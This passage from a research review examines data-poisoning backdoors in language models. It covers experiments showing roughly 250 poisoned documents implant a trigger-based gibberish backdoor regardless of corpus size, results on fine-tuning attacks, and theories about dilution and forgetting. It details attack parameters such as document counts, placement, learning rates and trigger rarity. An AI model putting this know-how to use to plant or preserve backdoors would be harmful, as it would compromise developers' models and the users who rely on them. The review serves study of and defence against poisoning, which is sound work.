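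Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) compared an opinion with a backdoor more directly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models for five passes on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. In one set, the poisoned examples were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the rest were excerpts from books. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which outsiders could fine-tune through a paid service, scored almost at the top of the scale for this bias.

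Another set was meant to teach a model to write insecure code if the prompt gave one year and safe code if it gave another. Most of the OpenAI models failed to learn this backdoor. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, when 100 of the examples were poisoned.

Here the opinion was easier to implant than the backdoor, plausibly because the backdoor had more competing text to overcome. The book excerpts presumably contained little or nothing about Biden, while at least 4,900 examples in the other set taught the model to write safe code in response to almost the same request. The trigger was also a year, which is far less distinctive than a string that occurs nowhere else. Backdoors may therefore need few poisoned examples only when the trigger is rare and nothing similar in the training data teaches the opposite.

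Later work has made the fine-tuning results look less durable. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time after supervised fine-tuning with 2% poison, about the same share as in Wan and colleagues' first experiment. Clean preference training then deactivated it. Wan and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning, so their figure of 100 examples applies to a model that gets no further training. But preference training doesn't remove every backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack survived it.

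### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn more from each poisoned document, this could hide the effect of dilution in Chinchilla-optimal experiments. In 2023 the evidence that they do was mixed. Wan and colleagues' name attack misled the 3-billion-parameter model more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. But when they tried to make models fail at any task, the smallest model's score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's (11 billion parameters) by only 25. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) found larger models more vulnerable, but only for certain behaviours.

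Bowen and colleagues criticised Wan and colleagues for testing three sizes of a single model without error bars. Bowen's team fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three poisoned datasets. The third dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests. They measured how much each model's score for the unwanted behaviour rose, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated how this rise depended on model size, controlling for the poison rate and the model series.

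Larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. If Bowen and colleagues used the natural logarithm in their regression, a model with ten times the parameters gained about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on the biased answers. The estimate for the code backdoor, about 0.06, was not statistically significant. The trend was probably reversed in Google's Gemma 2 series. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to poison, so the larger ones may not have been especially robust. Without that series, the trend was significant for all three datasets from the second pass onward.

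The trend may arise because larger models learn faster from any example, good or bad, or because their safety training is easier to undo. Only the first reason would help to explain a constant count of poisoned documents in pretraining, because a base model has no safety training to undo. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether harmless behaviours show the same trend, which would help to distinguish the two.

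The lowest poison rate in these experiments was 0.5%, which is 500 times the rate at which the gibberish backdoor still worked in pretraining. Bowen and colleagues found no sign that the trend weakened at the lower rates they tested, but they caution that none of those rates was below 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned pretraining data, found larger models more vulnerable only to the attack that makes a model copy its prompt. At 0.1%, their gibberish backdoor worked almost every time at every model size, so it couldn't have shown much difference between sizes. Souly and colleagues have since found that the same small number of documents works on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and Graf and colleagues have found that larger models keep less of an implanted preference after fine-tuning. Larger models seem more susceptible to many fine-tuning attacks, but this is not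 a general rule for poisoning.

### A single corpus size

Zhang and colleagues used a single corpus size, so their experiments couldn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of the poison rate. Reducing the rate from 0.1% to 0.001% didn't separate them either, because it also cut the number of poisoned documents by a factor of 100. Wan and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues also kept the size of their training sets fixed within each experiment.

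Comparing the five model sizes can't show how corpus size affects an attack, because all five models were trained on the same data with the same fraction of poison. The amount of training per parameter did vary, from about 14 tokens in the largest model to about 166 in the smallest. The comparison shows how model size affects an attack when the data stays the same, which is useful for interpreting other experiments.

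The gibberish backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, or 0.001%. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 150 million poisoned tokens if the backdoor requires the same share, but still only a million if it requires the same number.

The results fit Souly and colleagues' later count of 250 documents quite well. The gibberish attack had no clear effect with 100,000 poisoned tokens but did with a million. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, between those two amounts, although Souly and colleagues used longer documents and a different test.

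Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. A developer would learn how vulnerable its real training process is without extrapolating from a model trained on 5% of the usual data. The test would add little expense, since the run has to take place anyway, but the developer would be releasing a model with known backdoors in it. Outside researchers can't run such a test, but they can train smaller models on corpora of different sizes with the same poisoned documents in each, as Souly and colleagues did the following year.

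## October 2025: about 250 documents at every size tested

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a comparison missing from earlier experiments. They trained language models on corpora of different sizes and put the same number of poisoned documents into each. With 250 documents, a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish worked in every model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but with 100 it worked in none.

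### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and corpus size. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They repeated each training run three times with different random seeds, because runs with the same settings can produce different results.

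Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens. Such a document should be well under 1,000 tokens long, but Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680. This is probably because they drew the random tokens from the vocabulary of an OpenAI tokenizer, and the tokenizer they used for training split the resulting text into more tokens. The choice of tokenizer therefore affects the poison rates in this experiment but not the document counts.

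The researchers chose gibberish as the backdoor's output largely because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be tested at that stage, because a base model will continue harmful text with or without a trigger. Choosing gibberish limits the result to a behaviour that a base model almost never shows on its own and that has hardly any competing text in the corpus.

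Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is how improbable the tokens of a text are on average. A perplexity of 50 means each token is about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. They had each model continue the openings of 300 texts it hadn't trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the damage to the text is then easy to see.

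This figure is an average over 300 prompts, not an attack success rate, so it doesn't show how many prompts led to gibberish. The same rise could come from moderate damage to every answer or from complete nonsense in some of them.

### What 100 and 250 documents did

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, measured at the end of training. With 100 documents, perplexity after the trigger never rose sharply. The table gives the poisoned share of tokens in each corpus, calculated from average document length.

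| Parameters | Training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.0028% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 0.0007% | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 0.00084% | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 0.00021% | 0.00053% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
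| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00006% | 0.00016% |

The backdoor did not need a fixed share of the corpus. In the smallest corpus, 100 documents failed even though they made up 0.0028% of it, about 17 times the share at which 250 documents worked in the largest.

Faster learning in the larger model can't fully explain the reversal, because it also appears between models of the same size. At 600 million parameters, a share of 0.0028% failed and 0.0018% worked. At 2 billion, 0.00084% failed and 0.00053% worked. These comparisons are better evidence for counting documents, rather than measuring their share, than the headline comparison between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

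But they cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes and only the two smallest models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have offset some of the dilution over the rest of the range.

According to Anthropic's account of the study, the four Chinchilla-optimal models behaved almost identically with 500 poisoned documents. All of them began producing gibberish between roughly 25% and 55% of the way through training, and their perplexity had risen by about 355 to 460 at the end. Their results varied more with 250 documents. The 2-billion-parameter model changed first, at about 45% of training, and the two largest followed at 55 to 60%. The smallest model changed only at about 75%, and its perplexity had risen by around 240 at the end, roughly half as much as the others. Poisoned documents made up the largest share of the smallest model's training data, so it should have been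 affected most if the effect depended on that share.

The figure of 250 is approximate. Perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after about 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter models. The minimum may therefore be only a little above 100 for the larger models and close to 250 for the smallest. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250.

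The experiments also included no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and none was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold in larger models.

### Changing the mixture

Pretraining from scratch is too expensive to test many ways of mixing poison with clean text, so Souly and colleagues used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during training. Anyone can load one and continue training almost exactly as EleutherAI did.

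A different backdoor made Pythia switch from English to German after the trigger, which requires coherent text. This result makes it harder to argue that a small number of poisoned documents can only make a model's output incoherent. But Pythia could presumably write some German already, in which case the poison only had to teach it when to do so.

One set of runs resumed training from the halfway point and continued for 300 steps with between 0.1% and 5% of samples poisoned. Each step uses one batch, which for Pythia is 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, so the model saw about 300 poisoned samples over the whole run at 0.1% and about 15,000 at 5%. Attack success rates were similar when runs had reached the same number of poisoned samples, even though a run at 0.1% had to go through fifty times as much text as a run at 5% to reach that number. Even 0.1% is about 600 times the poisoning rate in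 the 13-billion-parameter model, so these runs support the count hypothesis at much higher concentrations than the main experiment did.

Souly and colleagues tried batches that were 10%, 25% or 50% poison, and inserted them at every training step, every second step or every fifth step. A higher share of poison in each batch raised the number of poisoned samples needed, while inserting the poisoned batches less often hardly changed it.

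They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A batch that is half poison contains 512 poisoned samples but produces only one update, so most of those samples add little. They leave testing this to later work. Such clustering would matter little for an attacker on the open web, because nearly all of 250 documents scattered over 260 billion tokens would land in different batches if the batches were the size of Pythia's.

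A test of when poison appears in training fits the same idea. The researchers took three Pythia checkpoints, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 batches (roughly 73 billion, 149 billion and 298 billion tokens of clean text), and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned samples. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no visible difference. The attack took only four updates, but those batches contained 4,096 poisoned samples, many times more than 250.

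To keep the comparison fair, Souly and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model. The attack took about the same number of batches with Pythia's original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, although the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

When the researchers went on training backdoored Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier, even though every mixture had started at almost 100% success. They compared only three mixtures and don't claim to know why the speeds differed.

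The researchers also poisoned the latest checkpoint with five batches and then let it finish its original training on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the drop came early. Right after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but this almost stopped during the clean training. Scores on eight standard benchmarks differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor.

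The 72 models trained from scratch provide little evidence about this decay, because their poison was spread evenly throughout training and no long stretch of clean text followed it. Documents that a developer uses only in an early phase might have much less effect by the end of training.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples while keeping the model the same. The attack's success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of the harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it.

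For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. They kept this ratio while increasing the rest of the clean data, which was harmless instructions, to 100,000 examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data gives little protection, but it didn't test the effect of 100,000 extra refusals. Those might protect better, since most of the OpenAI models in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues failed to learn a backdoor when nearly all of the data taught the opposite behaviour.

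Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to switch languages, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The harmful-request backdoor also worked, but it took more poisoned examples than in Llama. The researchers couldn't find out why, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models.

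The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. A hundred times more clean data barely changed the number, but raising the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates. An attacker can't see or control the learning rate, and the same number of documents could easily have different effects at two companies that train on the same corpus with different learning rates.

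Poisoning also worked best when the researchers mixed the poisoned examples evenly through the fine-tuning data. When they put them all at the start, the clean examples that followed eventually removed nearly all of the effect. Putting them all at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples if the learning rate stayed constant, but had little effect if the learning rate shrank towards the end of the run, as is common.

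Twenty poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run left a backdoor that partly survived the clean training that followed, but the same twenty at the end didn't implant one. The clean fine-tuning had apparently made the model harder to poison without fully removing a backdoor it had already learned. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

### The fitted curves

An appendix to the paper goes beyond "little effect" and estimates how the requirement grows. Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search through many combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits the data. With $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and $n$ for the size of the dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) in fine-tuning came out as

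$$\text{ASR}_{\text{Llama}} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}} \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{GPT-3.5}} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent on the dataset size $n$. Once the exponent is close to zero, the result is almost the same whether $n$ is 1,000 or 100,000. Solving the Llama formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. In general, the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$.

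The shape of these curves is more reliable than the numbers in their formulas. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the printed formula predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but in the experiments it took 50 to 90. Rounding could explain the difference, because the paper gives the base as 0.9, and a base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would raise the prediction to 54 to 63.

For pretraining, the search found a formula without $n$:

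$$\text{ASR}_{\text{Pythia}} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

It reaches 80% when $\beta$ is a little over three. That makes sense only if $\beta$ stands for fully poisoned batches here, as in the test with the three checkpoints. So the formula's support for the claim that pretraining attacks don't depend on corpus size at all comes from a few checkpoints of a single model, not from the 72 models. Souly and colleagues warn that a slightly different range of data, or a different set of permitted operations, could produce another formula, which makes these curves unsuitable for predicting what happens at 15 trillion tokens.

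### After post-training

Souly and colleagues write that they didn't assess whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They ran a small simulation of it, and the pretraining backdoor didn't survive.

The simulation used the Pythia models that switched to German. Since German answers represented bad behaviour, the researchers made a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 examples in which an assistant answers German questions in English. Training on this set cut the attack success rate to almost zero, whether or not they first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions. The backdoor persisted slightly more in two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had acquired it in fine-tuning. A hundred such examples cut their attack success rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

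This was a severe test because the examples trained the model directly against the attacker's chosen behaviour. It is a fair stand-in for safety training against harmful requests, where developers teach refusal directly. But a developer who doesn't know about a gibberish backdoor has no reason to collect examples against it, so the test is unrealistic for that kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly persisted through post-training, though they used more than 250 poisoned documents.

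The best-known number in this field, 250 documents, describes base models, because Souly and colleagues didn't put the 72 gibberish models through post-training. For a more complex behaviour, 250 documents can be too few. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), they left no working backdoor in agents with up to 4 billion parameters after post-training.

### What "near-constant" covers

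The number of documents needed didn't visibly rise across corpora that differed in size by a factor of 43. "Near-constant" is a fair description, but the number could still grow slowly. Suppose it grew by 20% with every doubling of the corpus. Over the fourfold range that Souly and colleagues tested at a fixed model size, it would rise by 44%, which would be hard to distinguish from the differences between runs. From 260 billion to 15 trillion tokens, it would rise from 250 documents to about 730, whereas keeping the same share of the corpus would require about 14,400. Even with that growth, dilution would protect large models far less than the share hypothesis implies.

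The figure of 250 applies more narrowly than the general finding, to one behaviour and one kind of document, in which most of the text is poison. Graf and colleagues use 250 as the target when they estimate that someone poisoning web comments would have to attempt 100,000 to a million pages. But nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect as 250 long stretches of gibberish.

Anthropic raises a related doubt about counting in documents, because an attacker who was certain of getting one page into the corpus could just make that page longer. This is one reason Anthropic thinks the finding is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty has always been getting any text in. But Souly and colleagues didn't test whether one very long document has the same effect as 250 separate ones. If the number of updates determines the effect, the answer would depend on how the developer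 splits and shuffles long documents.

Summaries have tended to drop these conditions. Souly and colleagues' announcement at Oxford describes the backdoor as possible "regardless of model size or training data volume", without mentioning that the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents the result as a general rule that the effectiveness of poisoning depends on the number of samples, not the rate. A study of a few simple backdoors doesn't support a rule that broad. Souly and colleagues note in their appendix that most of the well-known attacks only make a model's output collapse, and they name belief manipulation as one of two exceptions.

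*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment produced gibberish, not data theft, and did so in models much smaller than the leading ones. On this reading, the result makes poisoning a frontier model more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in one. Anthropic says much the same about its own study, and adds that earlier work found insecure code and the bypassing of safety training harder to implant than gibberish.

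### Later tests

No other group appears to have repeated the 72 pretraining runs, which is unsurprising given their cost. Most follow-up work by late 2026 used fine-tuning, and it supports the count hypothesis but gives very different counts.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, but fewer than 750 never worked for the agent behaviour they studied. Chance also mattered a good deal near this threshold, where four runs with identical settings and almost identical training loss had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Souly and colleagues had three runs per setting, so a threshold measured that way could be off by some margin.

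The effect of model size is less settled. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with the pretraining experiment, where the attack took effect late in the smallest model.

*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability to backdoors in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that suppressed refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters, but only weakly at 4 billion and below. A misclassification backdoor worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most vulnerable to refusal suppression. A backdoor that steered sentiment worked at four of the smaller sizes and failed completely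 at 7 and 70 billion. The models come from different families, so size is not the only difference between them. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the same number of documents would work for every behaviour and every model.

Damage that needs no trigger may follow the share after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the poison rate $\varepsilon$:

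$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

This formula has no threshold, so less poison does less harm. Both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and training length. The models in each comparison trained for equally long, so the poison rate and the number of poisoned tokens rose together, and the fit alone can't prove that the rate is what matters. But Halder and colleagues needed much higher poison rates to study this kind of damage than the backdoor experiments used, and the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

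*Homeopathic Learning* found that clean data sometimes made a backdoor stronger. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never showed the backdoor behaviour, which was answering in German. Adding 100,000 clean examples in the same format made it answer in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present. Training longer on the poison alone didn't have this effect, and removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated it. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of their models misbehaved even without the trigger. In both cases, the clean examples seem to have helped the model connect the behaviour to the trigger, rather than only diluting the poison.

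## Why the count can matter more than the share

A language model learns from a poisoned document the way it learns from any other. At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. Training on the next batch adjusts the same parameters again, which can undo part of the change. Whether a few hundred poisoned documents have a lasting effect therefore depends on how much each one changes the model and how much of that change is undone by training on the text between them.

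### Gains and losses in pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training data. Each passage appeared ten times in some runs, 100 steps apart, as identical copies or paraphrases, and only once in others. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to certain phrases about the invented subjects.

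The probability jumped shortly after each exposure and then fell. Repeated exposures added up because some of the gain from one usually remained when the next came. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, which supports Souly and colleagues' suggestion that larger models can make up for dilution by learning more from each example. Earlier training on more text did not increase the gain. A checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained about as much per exposure as one that had trained on 170 billion.

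An earlier study of much smaller models, *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), found that longer pretraining did help models such as BERT and GPT-2 memorise new facts faster. The two results may be compatible, since even the earliest checkpoint Chang and colleagues used had already had a lot of training.

Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last exposure, then

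$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) = -a \ln\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model halfway through the checkpoints, $a$ was about 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, each doubling of the time since the last exposure removes about 17% of the original gain for copies and 15% for paraphrases. The model therefore loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 after that exposure as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors can also fade when training continues on clean text.

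This formula can favour either hypothesis, depending on how long complete forgetting takes. Suppose that a gain disappears completely after $H$ further tokens of training, and that $n$ poisoned documents are spread evenly over a corpus of $D$ tokens. Adding up what remains of each gain at the end of training gives a total effect, in units of one fresh exposure, of

$$E = a\,n\left(1 + \ln\frac{H}{D}\right) \text{ if } D \le H, \qquad E = a\,n\,\frac{H}{D} \text{ if } D > H$$

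When complete forgetting takes longer than the whole training run, the effect depends mostly on the count $n$ and only weakly on corpus size. For example, if $H$ is 100 times $D$, making the corpus ten times larger lowers the effect by about 41%. Once the corpus is larger than $H$, the effect depends on the share $n/D$, so making the corpus ten times larger lowers the effect by 90%. This calculation is rough because it ignores changes in the learning rate and treats all exposures as equal, although Chang and colleagues found that the first one adds the most.

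Chang and colleagues argue that a model will never learn a fact if the gaps between exposures are too long, however long it trains. They call the longest gap that still works the *learnability threshold*. The threshold depends partly on batch size. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made their estimate of the time to complete forgetting dozens of times shorter. The threshold probably also differs between facts and backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents in both their smallest corpus, where the documents were 24 million tokens apart on average, and their largest, where they were about a billion apart. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion apart, which nobody has tested.

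### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

The best evidence against a strictly constant count comes from research on memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus, so the actual number of copies was close to the assigned number.

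At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised nearly every kind of text less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens. Both versions were the same size, so a larger model couldn't make up for the dilution. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their result rules out a constant count for this kind of learning, but it would also fit a pattern where the number of copies needed grows more slowly than the corpus, such as three times as many copies in five times as much text.

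The 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one before it showed any memorisation. In a Chinchilla-optimal comparison, where larger models train on more data, the larger model's greater tendency to memorise would hide at least part of the effect of dilution.

Timing mattered as well. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the texts in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model hadn't memorised them. Inserting the same texts in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

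Souly and colleagues may have seen hardly any dilution when they varied the corpus for models of a fixed size partly because of what they measured. A gibberish backdoor either takes hold or doesn't, and once it has, a somewhat weaker association can still produce gibberish. Wei and colleagues used finer measures, such as the exact probability of a passage, which can detect a small loss. The amount to be learned was also very different, since each biography has its own names, dates and places, while all 250 poisoned documents teach a single rule.

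### What a rare trigger has in its favour

If the clean text never contains the trigger, the poisoned documents are the model's only examples of what follows it. The model's ordinary predictions for the tokens after the trigger are badly wrong, so each poisoned document causes a large change in the model's parameters, and these changes all go in the same direction. Clean batches also change those parameters as the model learns other things, but many of those changes probably cancel out.

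A larger corpus therefore adds a lot of text but very little that competes with the backdoor. Dilution can still weaken the backdoor, since the model partly forgot the invented government of Mars, which had no competing text either. But ordinary text doesn't systematically counteract the backdoor, as it would a poison that contradicts something well known.

For a subject that other people write about, a simple model shows how much difference this could make. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that $k$ poisoned documents face $m$ documents of competing text on the same subject, all of similar length, and that the model weighs them equally. The poison's share of the relevant text is then

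$$s = \frac{k}{k+m}$$

An obscure subject might have 50 competing documents and a famous one 500,000. The table shows what happens to 250 poisoned documents when the corpus grows tenfold and the number of competing documents grows with it.

| Subject | Competing documents | Share held by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, any corpus | 0 | 100% | No share to overcome |
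| Obscure, original corpus | 50 | 83% | 50 |
| Obscure, tenfold corpus | 500 | 33% | 500 |
| Famous, original corpus | 500,000 | 0.05% | 500,000 |
| Famous, tenfold corpus | 5,000,000 | 0.005% | 5,000,000 |

The last column can't be the whole requirement, because a model needs some minimum number of exposures to learn anything at all. If that minimum is $n_0$ and the attacker needs a share $s$ of the relevant text, the number of documents required is the larger of the two:

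$$k = \max\left(n_0,\ \frac{s}{1-s}\,m\right)$$

With $n_0 = 250$ and $s = 1/2$, the obscure subject requires 250 documents in the original corpus, where the minimum applies, and 500 in the larger one. The minimum doesn't affect the number required for the famous subject.

The tenfold growth of $m$ is also an assumption. If only 50 pages on an obscure subject exist and the corpus already contains them all, collecting more of the web adds none. The subject would stay easy to poison even as the corpus grew. Repeating the whole corpus wouldn't help a defender either, because it repeats the poison as often as the competing text.

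### Do models weigh text by volume?

The formula assumes that a model follows the amount of text on each side and has no independent preference for the truth. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its formal account of errors. In that account, a model's starting expectations reflect how often things occur together in the corpus, so it may choose a common association even when the details of the question point to a rarer one.

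*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests the idea more directly. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how each model divided its probability between the correct answer and all the wrong answers his error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer exactly half of that probability.

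When the wrong answers consistently followed one false rule, the correct answer received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. The small shortfall arose mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the correct answer received 59% in the main experiment's largest model (86 million parameters). Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer.

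Training therefore didn't favour the truth over a consistent falsehood, at least when the corpus contained equal amounts of each. A poisoner's documents would normally agree with one another, so they resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors. One of Krestnikov's false rules, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception. The model still favoured the correct answer in 55.6% of cases, and he can't explain why. His corpora are also far simpler than the web, where competing documents differ in style, length and source as well as in what they claim.

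### Thresholds when data is mixed

Models can also fail to learn rare facts at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text, then tested them on details such as a person's birthplace. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% or less of the training data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when they made up more than 30%.

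These shares are much larger than poison rates, but even when biographies make up 30% of the mixture, one person's biography accounts for only about one token in a million.

Longer training helped little below the threshold. At a 20% share, Gu and colleagues extended the run until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. This suggests that a fixed number of exposures is not always enough.

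Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training spends it where it reduces prediction error most. A rare fact takes up capacity but improves few predictions, so the model does better to spend that capacity on common patterns in the web text. A larger model has already learned most of the valuable patterns and has room for rarer facts. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, $f$, falls with its number of parameters $M$ as a power law, and experiments on another set of biographies gave

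$$f \propto M^{-1.152}$$

This has a consequence for poisoning, which Gu and colleagues don't discuss. The number of documents needed is proportional to the frequency times the corpus size. For Chinchilla-optimal models, where the corpus grows in proportion to $M$, that number changes as $M^{-0.152}$, which is almost flat. Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would lower it by about 37%, which would fit the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found.

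But under this account, if only the corpus grows, the threshold frequency stays the same, so the number of documents needed has to grow in proportion to the corpus. That didn't happen with the gibberish backdoor in models of the same size.

The capacity argument itself may explain the difference. Learning that random tokens follow a trigger takes up very little capacity and improves hundreds of predictions in every poisoned document. Storing one person's birthplace also takes up capacity, but it improves the prediction of only a few tokens. The backdoor is therefore probably worth learning at frequencies where the birthplace isn't. If so, the number of exposures would be the main limit on learning it.

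Real facts also seem to have thresholds that fall with model size. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open models on questions about subjects of varying popularity, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often each subject appears in training data. They looked for the popularity above which a model answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold was generally lower for larger models, although the rate of improvement differed between families. Page views are only a rough substitute for counting relevant documents, so these results don't show how many documents a model needs to learn a fact.

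In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies at an acceptable share of the mixture. When they removed half of the biographies and kept the total share the same, accuracy rose to 37%, because each remaining person appeared twice as often, which was enough to cross the threshold. A high poisoning rate spread across thousands of beliefs could therefore fail to shift any of them.

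### Damage to general quality

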